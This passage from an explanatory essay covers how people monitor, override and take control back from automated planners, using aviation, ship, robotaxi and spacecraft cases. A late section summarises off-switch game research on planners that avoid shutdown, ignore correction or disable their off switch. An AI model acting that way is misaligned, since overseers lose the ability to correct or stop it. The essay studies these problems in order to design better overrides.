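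Robotics researchers have not solved this problem. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) write that one of the field's persistent gaps is that methods for triggering intervention based on uncertainty are immature. They also warn that a robot can seem competent at each step while an early error goes unnoticed until the robot touches something. A check is therefore most useful just before a step that the robot can't undo, such as gripping a fragile object.

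An external trigger checks the planner against information from outside it. When the block-pushing planner stalled while forecasting progress, a camera-based trigger could have stopped the robot after ten planning steps without movement.

| Trigger | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's reported uncertainty | Conditions that get worse gradually | Stays silent if the planner is confidently wrong |
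| Disagreement with an independent sensor | False positions and rejected measurements | Misses errors that affect both sources |
| A forecast event that doesn't happen | Plans with observable milestones | Comes too late if the first milestone is the harm itself |
| A fixed limit on place, time or weather | Limits that designers know in advance | Misses new problems within the limits |
| A report from another person | Scenes that the planner can't represent | Depends on someone watching and being able to reach the operator |

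Designers can combine triggers, but the benefit depends on what each one misses. If an uncertainty trigger catches 20% of stuck solutions and an independent external trigger catches 70%, together they catch 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 76%, only 6 percentage points more than the external trigger alone. The uncertainty trigger is still useful for ordinary difficulties, but it adds little protection against stuck solutions.

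External triggers also take time. If a monitor checks the car against an outside source every two seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second can go 60 metres before the next check. Waiting for a second check to rule out a false alarm adds another 60 metres. If harm would occur before the monitor can confirm the problem and the driver can take over, the monitor should slow or stop the vehicle directly instead of requesting a takeover.

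### The Cruise crash

A fallback manoeuvre is also a plan, and it can be based on a wrong estimate of the situation. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. As its fallback, it then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

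Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified it as a side impact, so it tried to pull out of traffic. The taxi's left-side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs until the final stop, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision.

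Pulling over is sensible after a light side impact, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But before it moved, the taxi needed positive evidence that nobody was underneath it. Having no pedestrian on its list of tracked objects was not enough, particularly when it had just hit something. Staying put would have blocked a lane, which is much less harmful than dragging a person.

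Regulation 157 did not apply to this taxi, but its rules don't rule out a similar mistake. A car that has stopped after emergency braking may drive off by itself, whereas one that has completed its fallback manoeuvre can't move again without manual input. The regulation separately requires a car to respond to a collision that a competent and careful driver would recognise, but this helps only if the software classifies the collision correctly.

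A fallback manoeuvre should therefore depend on as few of the planner's estimates as possible. Braking in the lane requires less information than crossing two lanes to reach the hard shoulder, although it may leave the car in a worse place. Not every planner can use stopping as a fallback. An airliner has to keep flying, and a ship that stops its engines can still drift onto a reef.

### What a handover message must contain

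The accidents described so far suggest that a message to the person taking over needs six things:

1. Who has control now, and when that will change.
2. What the person must do first, and how long they have.
3. What triggered the request.
4. The current position, speed and nearest hazard, and what the planner will do next if nobody responds.
5. Which information is doubtful, and when an independent source last confirmed it.
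6. Any settings or commands still in effect.

The last item would have mattered to the Interflug crew at Moscow, who didn't know that the autopilot had left the stabiliser far out of position when it disconnected.

A driver with ten seconds to take over can't absorb all six parts of the message. The car should give the first two immediately, through sound or vibration and a simple picture, and the rest if there is time. Regulation 157 requires a picture of hands and a steering control but leaves explanatory text optional, so a car can comply without giving a reason for the request. A grid operator or airline scheduler usually has minutes, and should receive the whole message and repeat the main points back.

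A stuck planner would fill in the handover message's current position, speed and nearest hazard from its wrong solution. The message should therefore include at least one raw reading from outside the planner, such as a radar range, and label its source.

### Conditions for giving control back

Before returning control to a planner, the operator should establish that:

1. Somebody has found and removed the cause, or the planner no longer uses the faulty input.
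2. The planner's estimate agrees with an independent source.
3. A new fact changes the solution as it should.
4. The planner has completed a full cycle without help.
5. The planner is in the intended mode, with no old commands or temporary settings left over.
6. There is enough time to take over again if the planner fails.

Testing the third condition requires a fact of the kind that the planner previously missed. On the Royal Majesty, reconnecting the antenna and comparing the new position with a radar fix would have been a proper test, whereas turning the ship would have proved nothing.

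Regulation 157 allows the system to be switched on only if the driver does so deliberately and is available, the road and weather are suitable, and the car has passed its self-check and has no relevant failure. After a fallback manoeuvre, the driver must also restart the engine before switching the system back on. A restart can clear a temporary software fault, but it can't repair a damaged cable or enable the planner to recognise a traffic break. Even if the controls allow the operator to re-engage the planner, the operator should keep watching an independent source until the planner has handled the kind of change it previously failed to handle.

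## Designing the controls for intervention

A designer can give operators several options between leaving a planner alone and switching it off. A small correction is often safer than a takeover because the operator doesn't have to do the planner's whole job. But some corrections have no effect on a stuck solution, and a planner can undo others within seconds, as happened to the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

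### Six ways to intervene

The table runs from the lightest intervention to the heaviest, judged by how much of the planner's work the person replaces.

| Intervention | Works on a stuck solution if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an input | The planner accepts the new value and uses it | The planner rejects it, or the faulty source overwrites it |
| Add a constraint | The planner can obey it without knowing the true situation | The planner checks it against its wrong estimate |
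| Choose another plan | The estimate is right and only the choice of plan is out of date | Every plan on offer starts from the same wrong estimate |
| Order a new computation | The planner has the new facts but hasn't used them yet | The wrong estimate or old record is still there |
| Take manual control | The operator has an independent picture and the planner stays out of the way | The operator relies on the planner's display, or the planner keeps acting |
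| Stop | Stopping is safe whatever the true situation | There is no safe way to stop, or the planner restarts |

Ordering a new computation does not correct wrong inputs, though it is tempting because it takes one button. If the Royal Majesty's officers had asked for a new route to Boston, a planner using the same GPS receiver would have produced a sensible route from the wrong position. In 2003, rerunning the Midwest grid operator's state estimator could not produce a good solution until staff corrected the list of lines in service.

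Constraints have a similar weakness. A forbidden zone around Bond Reef would not have stopped the Rosco Poplar if the software had compared the zone with the false GPS position. A minimum depth under the keel, measured by the ship's echo sounder, would not depend on that position. A speed limit is also useful because a car can keep to it without detecting what is ahead.

*When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) describes a display for choosing between plans. A robot crosses a map while avoiding enemies, and the screen shows its current path as a dashed line and a new one as a solid line, with buttons to stay or switch. The display offers this choice at regular intervals, and also when the current path no longer matches the balance of speed, stealth and fuel use that the person asked for, or when the new path goes round an obstacle on the other side. The person can also pause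 the robot and switch paths at any time. If the planner is stuck on one solution, the pause button matters most, because the prompts depend on the robot's own information. Even then, both paths could be dangerous if an enemy is missing from the robot's map. Shaikh and Goodrich had not yet tested the display with users.

Taking manual control of one machine can disrupt a plan that covers many. In *A Mechanism for Smoothly Handling Human Interrupts in Team Oriented Plans*, Farinelli, Marchi and colleagues (2015) studied robotic boats that collect water data, with a few operators managing 5 to 25 of them. An operator might have to steer one boat away from a danger it can't detect, and would then usually have to restart the whole team's plan. Farinelli and colleagues had the plan's designer specify in advance, for each stage, whether the boats should resume directly, restart or go through some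 intermediate steps first. In simulation, this cut mission time by up to 48% and the number of operator actions by up to 80%. The researchers also simulated the interruptions, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would use the controls.

An intervention that leaves most of the work to the planner can still take a lot of mental effort. Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by this effort, starting with pausing the system and then taking over detailed control. Changing data, thresholds or rules is harder because the person has to anticipate the effects. The highest levels involve experimenting with a change, planning for a future period and managing side effects on other processes. Herrmann derived this order from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it. The order suggests that an operator in a hurry should have a pause button within reach, and should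 change thresholds only when there is more time.

A full emergency stop is easy to press but can be hard to recover from. Herrmann argues that people therefore avoid it and let a process they doubt keep running, or find unofficial ways around it. Less drastic controls may make operators more willing to act early.

### Moving the target on the way to the Moon

The crew of the Apollo 11 lunar module had most of these choices during the landing on July 20, 1969. The guidance computer estimated the module's altitude, position and velocity from measured accelerations. A landing radar independently measured altitude and velocity, but the computer did not use the radar's altitude readings until the crew allowed it.

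The computer displayed the difference of about 2,900 feet between the radar's altitude and its own estimate. The crew and Houston judged the radar believable, and the crew keyed in the command to accept its data. The HAKUTO-R lander had no person to make this decision, and its software wrongly rejected the radar data.

Continuously displaying the altitude difference added work to the computer, which was already overloaded. When the computer raised an alarm, Houston offered to monitor the difference from the ground instead.

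The radar could not correct the computer's estimate of the craft's horizontal position. Neil Armstrong, the commander, noticed landmarks passing two or three seconds early. The craft was covering about a mile a second, so he concluded that it would overshoot the planned landing spot by a few miles. It landed about four miles beyond that spot.

Late in the approach, the computer displayed an angle, and Armstrong looked through a scale on his window at that angle to see where it was taking them. He could nudge a hand controller to move the target in small steps, and the computer would steer for the new place. The computer was wrong about its position on the Moon by miles, but the control would still work because Armstrong could choose the new target by sight, and neither he nor the computer needed a correct map position.

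The computer was steering the craft toward the boulder-strewn area around a large crater. Armstrong took over the craft's attitude (the direction it pointed), a heavier intervention than moving the target, and tilted it to fly past the boulders. The computer kept controlling the throttle to hold a steady rate of descent, which he could adjust with a switch in steps of one foot per second. He could also have taken over the throttle or abandoned the landing and climbed back to orbit.

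By Apollo 12, four months later, the crew could correct the input as well. During the descent, they typed in Houston's correction to the landing site's position, and they landed within about 600 feet of a robotic probe that had been on the Moon since 1967.

### What the display should show

Armstrong could choose well because he could see the computer's target and compare it with the ground. An operator needs to be able to make the same kind of comparison before touching any control. The table lists the minimum a display should show, along with what such a display might have shown the Royal Majesty's officers at 20:30 on June 10, just before the fishing boats called.

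| Content | On the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|
| Active mode | Dead reckoning, no satellite position |
| Age of data | Last satellite position 31 hours 19 minutes ago |
| Current target | Next waypoint on the track to Boston |
| Next action | Hold this course; BB buoy should be in sight by 21:45 |
| Facts the plan depends on | No sideways drift since 13:11 yesterday |

The last line would probably have been the most useful. An officer might not remember what dead reckoning leaves out, but anyone on that bridge could feel the wind and see that the assumption was unsafe. Listing every assumption would make the important ones hard to find, so a designer should include only those that could become false during the operation and would ruin the plan if they did.

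The ship-classification company DNV (2023) presents a similar scheme for automated collision avoidance at sea. Its layers show the objects the system has detected, its assessment of the risks, the actions it plans and how it is carrying them out, so an officer can find where an error begins. If a fishing boat is missing from the first layer, there is no point in studying the planned turn.

The display also needs to show data that can reveal when the planner is wrong. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) proposes fourteen design rules. Because automation can't reliably detect when it no longer matches the world, the paper recommends that displays show the data it uses beside other available data. On the Royal Majesty, this would have meant plotting the Loran-C position next to the GPS position. The crew could see the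 two receivers' coordinates only as separate rows of figures, but two marks many miles apart would have been hard to overlook.

Jalaeian and colleagues also rank displays by how strongly they interrupt, from showing information neutrally, through highlighting and recommending, to blocking the user's work or taking control. They advise interrupting no more strongly than necessary, because a misleading interruption does more damage than a misleading figure in a corner of the screen. The display could therefore always show the age of the data and sound an alert only when that age passed a limit.

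These rules draw on 120 articles and two rounds of comments, the first from eight practitioners and the second from thirteen. The comments helped clarify the rules, but they don't show that designs following the rules work better. Jalaeian and colleagues call for tests of that.

### Does showing the planner's reasoning help?

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows how a planner reached its answer. They hope such displays will help people follow good advice and reject bad advice more often, though only rejecting bad advice matters when the planner is stuck on a solution.

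*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students assigned unmanned vehicles to missions. A program recommended one of two vehicles based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and it was right 75% of the time. Each student did 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a display that also showed how the program had scored the vehicles. If the program had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the second display, so an attentive student could find the error.

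| Measure | Basic display | Display with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The extra information made students faster and slightly less burdened. Over 100 missions, it raised correct choices from about 82 to 86, but almost all of the gain came from accepting good advice. The one-point difference in rejecting wrong advice was not statistically significant. The students also became more inclined to agree with the program in general. Their trust rose although the program was no more reliable, and the extra trust was unwarranted when its recommendations were wrong.

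About half the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, meaning 90% or 60% likely to be right. Seeing this rating made no overall difference, but students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations marked with lower confidence and 64% of those marked with higher confidence. Following the rating is reasonable when it is accurate, as it was here, but a planner that has stopped updating may give inaccurate ratings.

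The benefit of transparency may depend on whether people expect errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* used a similar task and varied how reliable the program was. Tatasciore and colleagues reported that more transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable program but not from a highly reliable one. People may not have looked closely at the highly reliable program's explanations, in which case explanations don't prevent complacency.

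Other results on transparency are mixed. In an experiment by Bhaskara and others, which Tatasciore and colleagues cite, transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a study with a simulated drone swarm in which trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections, while trust based on reliability led people to rely on the swarm more.

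*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two experiments on automated advice for avoiding collisions between ships. In the first, 72 students steered a simulated ship with help from a program that recommended the wrong direction in 4 of the 32 cases where the ship had to turn. The researchers told them beforehand that the program took account of the rules of navigation, which favour turning right. Students rejected wrong advice 32% of the time, compared with 15% in an earlier study whose program ignored those rules. They followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier study.

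People accepted more good advice and less bad advice, but the comparison is between two separate studies, and both the program and the explanation changed, so it is unclear which change helped. In the second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of 56 students the program's confidence. Those students followed wrong advice 61% of the time, and the others 51%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result does not support the idea that a confidence figure helps people catch errors.

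Explanations seem worth providing because they save time and reduce workload. But I don't expect them to replace an independent reading as protection against a stuck solution, because an explanation shows only how the planner reached its solution from the facts it had.

### Why an override must hold

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS. If the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too far while a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS kept calculating that the nose was too high, whatever the aircraft did.

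Pilots could interrupt MCAS and move the stabiliser back with the electric trim switches on the control column. But MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches, and each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot reverses only 2 of those 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees further nose-down after five rounds, even though the pilot has overridden the software every time.

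The captain of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS, which automatically trimmed the nose down, more than 20 times on October 29, 2018. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. Pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS.

A pair of cut-out switches could stop the automatic trim by removing power from the electric trim motor. Another crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. However, the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

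On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim after MCAS had already moved the stabiliser nose-down. The aircraft was flying at about 340 knots and accelerating, with its engines still near take-off power. Air loads grow with the square of airspeed, so other things being equal they are about 1.85 times as high at 340 knots as at 250. Pulling back on the column to hold the nose up put further load on the stabiliser mechanism. The first officer tried the manual trim wheel and reported that it wasn't working. The flight data suggest that the crew then turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

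Jalaeian and colleagues use these crashes, which killed 346 people, to argue that automation must defer to people. The design gave the pilots no lasting override, but other failures also contributed. For example, Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash, and high speed made the second crew's task much harder.

Boeing's redesign, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if their readings differ too much. MCAS can now activate only once each time the sensors show a high angle, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column.

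### Rules for an override

An override should last until the operator ends it, and the planner should never re-engage silently. For ordinary interventions, Herrmann instead recommends a temporary override. Truck drivers sometimes switch off automatic braking because merging cars make it brake unnecessarily, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann would give them a button that suspends the system for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it has.

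A temporary pause suits a driver who wants to get past one junction and has no reason to doubt the system. It is dangerous if the planner's estimate is wrong, because pausing doesn't correct the estimate. Designers should therefore provide both a temporary pause and a lasting disconnection, and make them look and feel different. Because operators may forget that they have disconnected the planner, it can remind them that it is off without taking control.

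An override must take no more effort than a person can manage in the conditions where they will need it. Designers of a trim wheel need to measure the force required to turn it at the highest likely speed, with the stabiliser as far out of position as the automation can put it. For a scheduling program, the effort depends on how many corrections a person has to make. If 1,000 crew records are wrong and each takes a minute to fix, one person needs almost 17 hours, so the program needs a way to replace the whole list at once.

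The planner should have one obvious disconnect that works in every mode. At Nagoya, the pilots pushed on the control column, which disconnected the autopilot only in some modes. Disconnecting the planner should also leave the operator's own tools working. On the 737 MAX, a switch that disabled only MCAS would have let the pilots keep their electric trim.

Finally, the planner needs a corrected estimate of the state of the world before it gets control back, because a person who fixes a problem by hand changes that state and the planner may not detect the change.

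*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model directs two household robots to collect rubbish. Without human help, a robot would sometimes drop an object, fail to notice and keep searching for it. When an action fails, the model can now request help from a remote operator, who takes control of the robot, does the job and reports the result in ordinary language, for example that the towel is now on top of the other robot. The model then updates its plan.

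Twelve people tried three arrangements. In each, the robots had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish. They collected none by themselves, an average of 1.6 with help on demand, and an average of 2.7 when a person controlled them throughout. The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant, but an experiment with only 12 people could easily have missed a real difference.

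Hasegawa and colleagues did not test help without the report, so the results don't show how much updating the plan contributed. All participants tried the arrangements in the same order. Operators were told to wait until the robot requested help, which limits the system's usefulness when the robot is stuck on a solution. A robot that wrongly registers success won't request help, so the operator needs a way to intervene without a request.

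### Will the planner accept correction?

MCAS simply followed its programming, which didn't include a goal of staying on. A planner that chooses actions to achieve a goal, however, might treat an override as an obstacle, because it can't achieve the goal once somebody has switched it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses when such a planner would have a reason to leave its off switch working. The planner's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it may be uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the human by proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

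Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20, while switching the planner off is worth 0. A perfectly informed human would allow the action if it were worth +10 and stop it if it were worth −20.

| Planner's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
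| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

Deferring doubles the expected value because the human's decision gives the planner information. If a planner is certain that the action is worth +10, the expected value is 10 whether it acts or defers, so deferring adds nothing.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the expected value of deferring in this example falls to 8 − 12e. Deferring is still better than acting at once if the human is wrong less than a third of the time. If the planner is instead 99% sure that the action is good, then by its own estimate acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should defer only if the human is wrong less than about 2% of the time.

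A planner that is confident in a wrong solution has the least incentive to accept correction, even though it has the greatest need for it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version of the off-switch problem where the human sends the planner a message about their preferences. If the human is not fully rational, the planner will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

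However, a planner is sometimes right to ignore a human. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The 2026 paper *Revisiting the shutdown problem* therefore defines how a planner should behave relative to particular circumstances.

 

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows a planner to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Earlier definitions ruled out any attempt to cause a shutdown.

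*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if the planner knows things the human doesn't, its best policy may sometimes be to avoid shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly rational human. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the planner defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a planner of this general kind will respect shutdown if four conditions hold, including that it knows what the human has observed. The Royal Majesty's autopilot could not have met that condition, since it had no access to what an officer saw through the window.

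Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a more basic objection. The argument for deferring assumes that the planner's model of what people might want is correct, but people most need an off switch when something in the planner is wrong.

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, while a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct and can advise the planner. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the planner values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this, because none is worth more than 2.

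Giving the faulty planner a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because it calculates no benefit from obeying. If engineers instead hard-code it to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and shut the planner down if it does anything else, which gives an average result of 0.9. But this protection fails if the planner can find a route to its goal that avoids the point where the human could stop it.

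Carey also considers rewarding the planner for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a correctly functioning planner shut down when it should be working. If the reward exactly matches what the planner would lose by stopping, the method fails when avoiding the switch brings even a slight benefit.

Carey concludes that engineers should look for overrides that need less of the system to be correct, such as an override that relies only on one small module they can verify. The 737 MAX's cut-out switches met that standard in one respect, because they removed power from the trim motor whatever MCAS had calculated. If a planner can anticipate an override, engineers also have to check that it can't disable the switch or cause the harm before anyone reaches the switch.

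## Staffing, training and testing

An override depends on a person who is available to use it and has practised doing so. In December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco sent their remote assistants more requests than the assistants could answer promptly, and some of the cars blocked traffic while waiting for a response.

### How many planners one person can supervise

A rough staffing estimate requires knowing how long a planner runs before it needs a person and how long that person then spends on it.

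planners per person = (time running alone + time with the person) ÷ time with the person

If a robotaxi runs for two hours and then needs one minute of help, one person could in theory support 121 cars. In practice the number is lower, because that figure assumes each car needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. When requests arrive at random, some overlap and cars have to wait.

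The formula also covers only planners that request help, which a planner with a stuck solution may never do. To find one, somebody has to check planners that seem to be working. A person who spends 20 seconds on each car and returns to it every ten minutes can watch 30 cars. On these figures, a fleet of 3,000 needs about 25 people to answer requests and another 100 to look for stuck planners that haven't sent one.

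### What the robotaxi companies disclosed

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often these staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that number, outsiders can't work out whether a company has enough remote staff.

Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide "at any given time" and more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employs 70 assistants, but the figure in the letter is for people on duty at once. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week, so Waymo would need about 294 people working 40 hours each.

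The ratio of 43 is only approximate. Not every vehicle is on the road at once, which makes the workload lighter. But Waymo (2026) explained in a public statement that the 70 include a team that deals with crashes and police. Also, assistants may answer only the types of question they have passed a test for, and the fleet has grown by about half since February.

Waymo's assistants respond when a car sends a question, on average within seconds, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers, which suggests that 70 people are enough on a normal day. But because the assistants don't watch the cars, they aren't looking for one that should have sent a question and didn't. Tesla's remote staff likewise connect to a car only when software assigns them a request, but a passenger can also request help, which doesn't depend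 on the car's own estimate of the situation.

Tesla gives its remote staff the most control. As a last resort they can drive a car directly, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, and as of February had never used it outside training.

Markey's office is concerned about transmission delays, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that disclosed them. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph covers 1.3 metres in that time, so the delay matters for Tesla, which did not disclose its delay. Transmission delay matters much less for a stationary car waiting for advice, because the wait for a free assistant can be thousands of times longer.

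### When every vehicle asks at once

If each of 3,000 vehicles sends one request every two hours and each answer takes one minute, 25 requests arrive per minute and keep 25 assistants busy on average. Random variation would seldom push the number of busy assistants above 40, so 70 assistants have plenty of capacity. They could check every answer twice, which might have caught the mistake that sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin.

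Suppose a power cut causes every vehicle to send a request every ten minutes. The fleet then sends 300 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 70, so the queue grows by 230 a minute.

The queue soon grows more slowly, because vehicles that are already waiting don't ask again. If W vehicles are waiting or getting an answer, the others send (3,000 − W) ÷ 10 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when the assistants can keep up with those requests:

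(3,000 − W) ÷ 10 = 70, so W = 2,300

By then only 700 vehicles are moving, and each request takes about 33 minutes (2,300 ÷ 70). Most of the queue builds up early, with about 1,450 vehicles waiting after the first ten minutes, so a manager who takes an hour to react is much too late.

| Change | Vehicles waiting | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300 | 33 minutes |
| 140 assistants instead of 70 | 1,600 | 11 minutes |
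| Half the vehicles off the road | 800 | 11 minutes |
| Each vehicle asks every 30 minutes instead of ten | 900 | 13 minutes |
| Answers take 20 seconds instead of a minute | 900 | 4 minutes |

None of these changes clears the queue alone, although the last two together would. To keep up by hiring, the company would need about 270 assistants on duty, most of them idle on a normal day. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) quotes a commentator who says that China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. That ratio would mean 1,000 people for this fleet. When every vehicle sends the same question, answering it once for all of them costs much less than hiring enough people to answer each vehicle separately.

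The example assumes that every vehicle stops until it gets an answer. Waymo's cars usually resolve the question before an answer arrives, so the example is a worst case for a fleet like Waymo's.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. A later Waymo filing (2026) to California's Public Utilities Commission gives the times.

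| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights fail, and the cars cope without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent at least some time operating in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of just under two each. KQED and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), mistook the number of stops for the number of vehicles and wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* correctly describes them as stoppages.

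The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the backlog. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo counted 62 cars that somebody had to retrieve, and SFCTA counted at least 63.

A few badly placed cars can do harm that those percentages don't measure. SFCTA reports that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

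Waymo has not published the request rate, so nobody outside the company can fit the queue model to that evening. But if 829 cars had each sent a request every ten minutes, the total would have been about 83 requests a minute, more than 70 assistants could handle if each answered one a minute. The outage affected only one city, but the assistants were serving the whole fleet.

Phil Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. Waymo's explanation supports that view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller, and adapted them to the fleet's current size only after the outage. The requests were a sensible precaution for each car but became a hazard when hundreds of cars sent them at once.

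Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free certain cars first. Answering requests in the order they arrive would then waste time on cars that were still blocked.

Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there that information and cuts the number of requests. These changes address the right problem but are specific to power cuts, and an earthquake or a flood would raise different questions. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told city supervisors that it could add assistants as demand rose, but would not say how many.

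Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a more general safeguard in its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available. This works whatever the reason for the cars' requests, provided the company acts within minutes. The company should also stop sending cars into the affected area before it calls others back, because a car returning to its depot may have to cross the same dark junctions.

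A California law gave companies until July 1, 2026, to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. That would have helped the dispatcher, but the person who answers still needs some way to move the car.

### Skills that fade

When a planner fails, people may have to do its work themselves, as Southwest's crew schedulers did with pencil and paper. Whether they can still do it depends partly on how often they practise.

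*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Casner, Geven and colleagues, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

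The skills that had faded are the ones a person needs to notice that a solution has stopped updating. When an airline has its pilots fly by hand with the map display on, they are therefore practising the skills they remember best.

Newer evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced software for spotting adenomas. Before the clinics had the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After its introduction, the rate was 22.4% among patients examined without it.

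The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study compared two periods that differed in more than the software. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may miss more. The result is a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it does not yet prove that the software caused the loss.

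### Drills without an alarm

Most emergency training starts with an obvious sign that something is wrong, and trainees can often tell from it what the problem is. Casner, Geven and Williams tested the effect on eighteen airline pilots in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The pilots responded well to emergencies that unfolded as they had in training, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

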